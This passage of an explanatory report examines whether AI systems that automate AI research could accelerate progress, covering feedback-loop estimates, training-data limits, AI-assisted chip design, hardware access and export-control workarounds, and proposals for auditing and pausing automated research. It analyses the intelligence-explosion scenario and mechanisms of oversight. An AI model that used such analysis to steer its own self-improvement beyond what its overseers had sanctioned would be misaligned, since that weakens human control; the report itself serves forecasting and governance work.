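| Returns get worse by 2030 as easy ideas run out | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden allow a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They differ most from Ho and Whitfill in the fourth row, where they cut *r* by a quarter instead of two-thirds to account for fixed experiment compute. With the larger cut, the same chain of adjustments would end at about 0.5. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends heavily on how much experiments matter, which nobody has measured well.

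Newer estimates of software progress also leave the question open. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, with the growth rate of effort unchanged, *r* would be about twice as high. But Epoch AI's newsletter considers an explosion less likely than before, because some of the measured progress depended on larger training runs.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

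They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, which is equivalent to about 6-fold a year. The next eight doublings take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. All nine take about 17 months and improve the software 512-fold. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

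In the same equation, all later doublings together would take less than two more months, after which software quality would be infinite. That is a good reason not to trust the equation far beyond the point where Chan and colleagues stop. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and it includes no limit on how much research can happen in parallel.

The *λ* of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With their *λ* and the same *r*, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up requires about three years and a millionfold improvement in software.

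The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data and the time needed to train each new model. The historical estimates of *r* come from years in which compute grew quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this probably makes them too high. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run. The calculation also assumes that progress starts at its present pace, with no immediate jump when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand human ones.

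### Years of progress in one year

The Forethought simulation includes that jump. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the research labour. Davidson and Houlden guess that software progress then immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with 8 as the middle value. Their evidence includes guesses from five AI researchers, which ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast for AI progress as a whole.

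After the jump, the time for each doubling changes according to

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))*

where *p* measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. With middle values of 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration than the 76 percent of Chan and colleagues. The simulation also lowers *r* a little after every doubling, until it reaches zero at a ceiling on how good software can get.

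Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, to which hardware and software contributed equally. With hardware fixed, three years of progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

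The forecast depends almost entirely on the size of the initial jump. The jump's values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so 60 percent are above 6 and 17 percent are above 20. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, three years of progress in one year would require a speed of 6, and ten years would require 20. Across all the runs, the feedback loop seems to change the one-year odds very little, so the forecast is no more reliable than the guesses about the jump.

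Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers. Their forecast starts only once AI can do all of the research. A 2025 pilot study by METR did not assume full automation. Experts in the study gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave 8 percent.

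### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems, which still share the work with people, already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure ability on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1*

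They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's data imply that tripling effective compute adds about 7 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 7 points have to triple research effort in turn, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent, continuously compounded.

The observed gain is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point, so 7 points raise research effort only about 1.9-fold and the feedback loop fades.

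Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the fourfold speed-up is the staff's own estimate and is for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If the speed-up is 1.55-fold, as Redwood Research guesses, the 9 percent drops to less than 3 percent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, a guess from Epoch AI's newsletter, and research inputs still grow 3-fold, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. The observed 9 percent would then be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

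An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If staff output doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the gain for each of the last 4 would be about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Narrow gains and ceilings

AI systems might speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. An agent can measure immediately whether a change makes code run faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new model design is better. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't speed up then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to speed up those parts.

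Some parts of the training process have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency. Developers have already made some of the one-time changes that brought large gains, such as removing duplicated text from web data.

Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. The loop requires AI systems to get better at improving algorithms, which they could do without getting much better at law or medicine. The usual reply is that a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a discovery possible but expect narrow acceleration to come first.

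Estimates of the limit on software improvement are highly speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training a future AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs an estimated 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement just to match human learning, though they allow for between 100-fold and a millionfold. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people learn under constraints that AI systems don't share, such as living too short a time to see much data and spending much of that time on things unrelated to their work.

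The total is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite is about 100-fold over three years, for reaching GPT-2's level of ability. Still, the comparison with people makes it unlikely that today's methods are near the limit.

AI progress can stop accelerating long before it reaches a limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number equal to the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains in research ability grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's example, that rate rises as 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction of the way to the limit. If the feedback had a constant strength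 of 5, the reproduction number would start at 2.5 and fall to 1 when *x* reached 0.6. Gains would then shrink over the remaining 40 percent of the way. A new kind of AI could move the limit and start another acceleration.

### Running out of data

Improving the software also requires training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. Examples written by people will also be less useful once AI systems do better than those people.

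Companies already train models on data that the models generated themselves. A model can write many mathematics problems and attempt to solve them, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass an automatic check. Agents can also practise in simulated environments that score their results. This works well for AI research, because an agent can change some code, run it and see the effect at once. In biology, checking a result may take months of laboratory work.

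A shortage of skilled people still limits how quickly developers can build good environments. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that work on resisting attacks needs top security testers, and few are available to hire. Companies have responded by increasing their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year, and some guesses put data generation at about a fifth of their compute.

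Davidson expects AI systems to learn from far less data once they are improving their own learning methods. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that automated researchers will find a more efficient method quickly, because they will probably be worst at inventing new approaches.

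Reed also argues that much of the knowledge AI systems would need is unrecorded. He suspects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. This objection is weaker for AI research, because AI companies already have detailed records of how their own staff work but far less data on how to run a chip factory.

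## AI that designs its own chips

Over several years, AI systems can help a company improve and expand its stock of chips. They can design better chips and improve the processes that make them, so that each new chip does more work. They can also help to build and run more chip factories and data centres, so that there are more chips. Forethought calls these the chip technology loop and the chip production loop, and both are much slower than the software loop.

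Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, the chip technology loop about 65 percent and the chip production loop about 80 percent. These are only judgements, but the order makes sense because software ideas get harder to find, while a second factory built from the plans of the first needs no new ideas and makes about as many chips.

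Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a factory for 2-nanometre chips, then the next generation of manufacturing, would cost about $28 billion, according to SemiMedia's *IBS* (2023). That factory would process 50,000 wafers a month. Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips.

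### One chip from first idea to installed racks

Jalapeño, the first chip that OpenAI designed for itself, shows how long the chip technology loop takes. It is an inference chip, meant for running finished models rather than training them. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its main processor.

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets what kinds of arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory it has and how data moves between them. Engineers then describe every circuit in a kind of code called RTL. They check the code in simulation, because fixing an error in finished silicon can take months. Then they turn the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. Sending the layout to the factory is called tape-out.

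When the first chips come back, engineers test them and get software running on them. They usually find something to improve and send a revised version through the factory. Volume production and assembly into racks come last.

| Stage reached | Date | Months since the start | Months if design took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | mid-2024 | 0 | |
| First RTL | about February 2025 | 7 | |
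| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 | 0 |
| First chips in the laboratory | by about May 2026 | 22 | 6 |
| First racks in use (planned) | end of 2026 | 29 | 13 |
| Most of the volume (planned) | end of 2027 | 41 | 25 |

Most of these dates come from Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The least certain is the date the first chips arrived. Shan and colleagues report that work on real chips had been going on for three months by late August 2026, which implies that the chips arrived around May. But ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an OpenAI slide showing Codex running on the chip in early 2026, so manufacturing may have taken less time.

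In June 2026, OpenAI advertised a much shorter schedule, describing the chip as developed "from design to production in nine months". ServeTheHome explains that the nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, so they exclude the seven months before and all the manufacturing afterwards. Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which Shan and colleagues still describe as extremely fast for a custom chip.

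Chip design costs are hard to establish. IBS estimated that designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). This is probably too high for most chips, partly because many designs reuse existing software. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* objected to an earlier IBS figure of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip because hardly anyone would be making such chips if they cost that much to design.

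Even a $725 million design cost is small next to the price of a large fleet of chips. Peddie's *OpenAI's Jalapeño* gives OpenAI's near-term goal as 100 megawatts of installed chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, that would cost about $3 billion, so design would add about a quarter. HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* reports a plan for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. That would take about $300 billion of hardware, and the same design cost would add about a quarter of one percent. Free chip design would save a company of OpenAI's size very little compared with its hardware spending, so the main attraction of free design is speed.

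### AlphaChip and the argument about it

AI had a role in chip design long before Jalapeño. AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, arranges the large blocks of a chip on its surface. It places them one at a time and learns by reinforcement, with the quality of the finished layout as its reward. Google has used it on several generations of its TPU chips. The researchers said that it did in hours what took engineers months, and that one of its layouts, a doughnut-shaped ring of components, surprised the engineers but worked better.

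Other specialists doubted that AlphaChip beat existing methods. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work and reported that commercial software and an older search technique often gave better layouts. AlphaChip's creators replied that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the system is trained on earlier chips, and had used far less compute. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum giving more detail about the method.

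The argument matters fairly little for the speed of the loop, because AlphaChip handled only one stage of chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out that AlphaChip doesn't invent the architecture or the rest of the design. The first AI tools from chip design software companies such as Cadence and Synopsys had similar limits. Engineers chose the goals, ran the tools and decided what to try next.

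### What AI did for Jalapeño

By 2026 AI systems were working on many more stages of chip design. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's models explored ways to build the circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking.

The measured gains are solid but modest. AI-assisted designs beat human ones by 56 percent on one multiplier circuit, 21 percent on a circuit for low-precision arithmetic and 10 percent on one that adds up results. Whole units of the chip improved less. The units that multiply matrices, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, became 10 percent smaller. If they took up half the processor, the whole processor would be 5 percent smaller. AlphaEvolve's simplification of a TPU circuit was a gain of the same kind.

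It is hard to tell how much time AI saved, because nobody designed the same chip without it. People chose the architecture, and Broadcom could reuse circuits from its earlier products. Shan and colleagues also credit generous spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

AI may have made a larger difference after the chips came back from the factory. A model needs small, tuned programs called kernels to run well on a chip, and the team had none for the models that outsiders wanted to test. The team used Codex to get three open models running fast within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so work on kernels can begin before the chips arrive.

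Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the previous-generation Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison, and they rate the two chips about equal on output per dollar. The test conversations were also shorter and simpler than those of a working agent.

### Agents that design a whole processor

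Some start-ups have gone further and given an agent the entire job of designing a chip. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the agent Design Conductor produced the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The start-up Verkor tested the design only in simulation, where it performed about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011.

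Redwood, from Architect Labs, is closer to the chips that AI needs. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then wrote and checked the circuits and low-level software in under two weeks. Redwood can run a model with more than a billion parameters, but it exists only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another. The company advertises 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but that figure is a projection for a chip that has not been manufactured.

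Both are far simpler than a leading AI chip. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, which also describes a shortage of engineers able to design at that scale. Agents that can design only simple chips could still ease the shortage by designing the routine parts of large ones.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate all of chip design. Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and improve each separately, while Ricursive's system works on the whole chip at once. Investors put $335 million into the company within about two months of its launch in December 2025, valuing it at $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks at the time.

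Goldie wants to design a chip in a week, which would make it worthwhile to build special chips for small markets such as spacecraft or virtual reality headsets. She also expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or about 390-fold over five years. To meet the demand she expects, the remaining factor of 26 would have to come from better chips and software, on top of the improvements already in the trend. Her forecast deserves some caution because she sells the proposed solution.

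AI companies are also becoming chip designers. Google has designed its TPUs for years, and in August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was looking at building its own chip, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training.

### If design took no time

When Ricursive launched, Goldie said that "the multi-year chip design process is holding back the field" (Ricursive Intelligence (2025)). Jalapeño's design took 16 of the 41 months between the first hiring and volume production. If an AI system had finished the design on the first day, volume production would still have been 25 months away, or 61 percent of the original wait.

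An experienced company can move through those later stages much faster. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño. Rubin systems were reaching customers by August 2026 and had brought in $20 billion by November. Nvidia took about a year to go from tape-out to large volumes, probably because it already had suppliers, software and factory capacity lined up.

Three chip generations of 41 months each take a little over ten years. In that time, a company that needed no time for design could complete five generations at OpenAI's pace of production, or ten at Nvidia's. If each generation doubled the work a chip can do, three generations would multiply it by 8, five by 32 and ten by about 1,000. A software loop with three-month generations would run through about 40 in the same period.

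Companies start designing each new chip before the previous one is deployed. OpenAI was well into its second generation, and had begun a third, before it installed its first. New chips can therefore arrive every year, but the AI systems that helped design each one are several generations old by the time it is in use.

AI systems could also shorten the later stages by finding faults in simulation, which would avoid a second pass through the factory. Jalapeño needed a second pass, though the revised version also does about 25 percent more work per watt. Speeding up the factory itself means improving machines and chemical processes, and each trial has to be run physically, which takes time.

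### When the successor doesn't suit the chip

The delay also makes it risky to build a chip around one kind of model. Leaving out unused features gives a specialised chip more room and power for the work it does, as All About Circuits explains. But the company has to choose the architecture years before most of the chips are running, and the AI systems that design successors may have switched to another kind of model by then.

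A chip's grid size can make it a poor fit for a successor model. Many AI chips multiply matrices on a square grid of arithmetic units. If the grid is 256 units wide and a model's matrices are 256 wide, every unit is busy. If the successor's matrices are 300 wide, the chip needs four grids to cover each one, and only 34 percent of the units do useful work. With grids 64 units wide, each matrix needs 25 grids, but 88 percent of the units are busy. Shan and colleagues say that Google's and Amazon's chips have large grids that can leave units idle in this way, and that Jalapeño handles smaller sizes.

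Whether to specialise a chip depends on how likely the model design is to change. Suppose a specialised chip does 1.5 times as much work as a general one on the design it was built for, but only a quarter as much on any other. The two do equal work on average if the chance of a change is 40 percent. If a new model appears every six months and each has a 10 percent chance of changing the design, about seven models appear over the 41 months of Jalapeño's schedule. The chance of at least one change is then 52 percent, so the general chip is better. Over 25 months, about four models appear and the chance is 34 percent, so the specialised chip is better.

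Specialisation therefore becomes safer as chip design speeds up and riskier as model design speeds up. If AI systems produced a new model every month, each with the same 10 percent chance of a break, the chance of at least one break within 25 months would be 93 percent.

OpenAI dealt with the risk by building a fairly general chip, Jalapeño. The balance between reading prompts, which mostly needs arithmetic, and writing answers, which mostly needs fast memory, has shifted as use has moved from chatbots to agents. Jalapeño does both jobs on the same chip. It also ran three models that OpenAI had not designed it for, but all three are mixture-of-experts transformers, so the tests don't show how well it would run a successor of a wholly new kind.

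A company that designs both the chip and the successor can also limit the successor to designs the chip handles well. That avoids wasting the hardware, but the AI designers would have to pass over any better model that didn't run well on it.

### How the loops add up

The software and hardware loops reinforce each other because better software makes AI systems better at chip research, and better chips let a company run more AI researchers. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up progress in others. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The technological feedback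 runs between the fields, and the economic feedback arises because higher output pays for more research.

A simplified version with two fields and no economic feedback shows why the loops can succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose AI systems do all of the research in both fields. Their research capacity is the quality of the software multiplied by the amount of computing hardware. If that capacity grows at a rate *G*, software improves at *r* × *G*, where *r* is its return to research effort, and hardware grows at its own return times *G*. Growth rates of things multiplied together add up, so

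*new growth rate of capacity = (r of software + r of hardware) × G*

Growth speeds up if the software and hardware returns add up to more than 1. Neither a software return of 0.8 nor a hardware return of 0.3 is enough alone, but together they make 1.1.

If AI systems do only part of the hardware research and the number of human researchers stays the same, only that part of the hardware return counts toward the total. It can still be enough because the return on chip research has historically been high. Economists including Charles Jones found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so the return was about 5. If AI did 5 percent of hardware research, hardware would add 0.25 to the total. That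 would raise a software return of 0.8 to 1.05, just past the threshold. The hardware return may fall as transistors approach physical limits.

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from their fuller model. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields lead to a singularity within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept the result in principle but note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would limit progress.

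The six years look too short for hardware to have its full effect. Like Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, the growth models behind this result are continuous, so in them a better idea for a chip helps at once. Six years is less than two trips around the chip technology loop on Jalapeño's schedule, and barely longer than it takes to build one advanced factory. Ord's objection about generation time applies especially to hardware, which has the longest generations.

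A slow hardware loop can keep the software loop from slowing down. With a software return of 0.8 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. The pace stays constant if hardware doubles once for every four doublings of software, because the extra chips run enough additional AI researchers to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, four doublings take about two and a half years, and chip production is already growing much faster than that requires. But if AI researchers sped up software progress tenfold, hardware would have to double every three months to hold that pace, and no chip factory has ever expanded so quickly.

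## Who can get enough hardware

A developer can train a successor only on chips that it owns or can rent, so the pace at which AI improves its successors depends on how many chips its developer can get. Equally good AI researchers would improve models faster at a company with a million chips than at one with a thousand. Even the companies with the most compute run short of it, and everyone else has to work with far less.

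### The largest developers

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. In a memo from April 2026, OpenAI boasted that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, while Anthropic planned only seven or eight by the end of 2027. But Anthropic's plan ends sooner and implies faster growth, at 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year compared with about 1.7-fold for OpenAI's. Plans on this scale often slip, and Tangermann cites reports that companies were delaying or cancelling roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States.

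*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026. At $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, Anthropic was paying for roughly three to five gigawatts. The true figure was probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies whose prices include a profit.

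*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model costs, and argues that three of them have little to show for the money.

Even the leading AI developers depend on their rivals for hardware. Anthropic rents Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centres, and Google, Amazon and SpaceX all develop their own models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the SpaceX deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, which is about the length of one main training run.

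### Sharing one pool of chips

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that it runs its chips as one shared pool for all its work and that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Tom's Hardware calculates that the company still used most of the pool for itself in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Compute spending, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
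| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in that half-year, or almost $7 for every dollar of compute that served paying customers. It could probably have earned more by giving them more chips, but it kept two-thirds of the pool for research. The company must therefore expect the next models to be worth more than the sales it gives up.

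If a company with 100 chips used 66 for research and 34 for customers, moving ten from customers to research would raise its research compute by 15 percent. If doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as in Forethought's simulation, progress would speed up by only about 9 percent. Customers would lose 29 percent of their compute, and the company would lose some of the revenue that would have paid for its next machines.

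The research share has to cover the main training run, experiments, and the AI systems doing the research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform alone. Safety research also needs chips, and in one week of July it got about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development and about 12 percent of the part AI systems directed.

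Anthropic can't end a shortage quickly, because it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for capacity it rents at short notice. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Smaller buyers have to compete for the capacity that contracts like these don't cover.

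### China's supply

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the site could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent in computing capacity to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

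China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes few chips, and they use much more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts and the cost at $6.4 billion. That is about 2.4 times as much power and money per unit of computing as at Colossus 2. The site is also growing slowly. Its first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which is 8 percent of the capacity it expects Colossus 2 to reach a year earlier.

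Chinese developers can also use foreign chips, but companies need a US licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The exporter must show that the sale won't hurt American buyers, the Chinese customer must adopt procedures that support the export controls, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

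The H200 is two generations older than Nvidia's Rubin. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Renting is the biggest gap in the rules. An organisation barred from buying a restricted chip can still use one over the internet, in a data centre outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It puts China's total, including domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips, at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

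The smuggled part of China's compute is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses and abuses compute unless sellers must identify their customers. Some accusations concern chips that never entered China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes claims that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded.

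Smuggled memory wouldn't be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's chip output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Getting finished chips or renting them is a more useful way around export controls.

### The lag of open-weight models

Chinese developers have much less hardware, yet they are months rather than years behind, at least on benchmarks. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each major open-weight release with the first public closed model that had scored at least as high.

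| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. The lag had grown from 64 days because it rises by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds on its own index that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, and the Institute for Progress puts China as a whole about six and a half months behind the United States. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was four to six months behind and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same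 scores earlier with models they kept private.

A lag of months is not strong evidence that hardware is a loose constraint, even though the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods should be only about 12 months behind. The institute's own estimate is 13 months, according to Heffernan.

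It attributes the other half of the difference to distillation from American models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably included AI companies training on Claude's answers.

Distillation could stop helping followers if AI systems began designing their own successors. Among the people Field and colleagues interviewed, half of those with a clear view expected the leading companies to keep their best AI research systems for internal use. If that happened, followers would have no teacher model to distil from, and the hardware gap would leave them closer to the full 13 months behind.

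A lag of a given length also leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer three months behind has methods about 1.3 times less efficient than the leader's. If automated research made software progress ten times as fast, the same lag would make its methods nearly 16 times less efficient.

Amazon's position is evidence that hardware alone isn't enough. It builds some of the world's largest data centres and designs its own chips, yet Ergo was about three months further behind than Moonshot's model. Raschka's figures suggest that compute determines which companies can compete at the frontier, while skill, data and the freedom to copy determine much of their ranking.

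### Universities and small firms

Open weights help small organisations less than the lag of about four months suggests, because downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. Mozilla's four-month figure applies to people who pay someone else to run the model.

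Training is further out of reach. A university group with 64 chips running day and night has about 560,000 chip-hours a year. The Olmo 3 models, which are far smaller than frontier models, took 6.85 million chip-hours to develop, so the group would need about 12 years to do the same. Repeating just the final training runs would take it under three years.

The same group could still do useful research. LinMix, which uses 1,024 tiny models to choose training text, takes about 205 chip-hours, or a little over three hours on 64 chips. The group could also refine small open models and find new methods that need little compute to test. But someone with a large machine would have to test those methods at frontier scale, so the group's best ideas are most useful to the companies that already have the chips.

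### Limiting the loop on purpose

Governments could use the scarcity of hardware to control the pace of AI development. As a first step, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring frontier companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would also help settle whether experiments are a bottleneck.

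Auditors could work inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and has begun publishing how it divides its research compute.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period, and more closely monitoring data centres that carry out automated AI research. They also want ways to pause particular research workloads in an emergency without stopping customers' work on the same machines.

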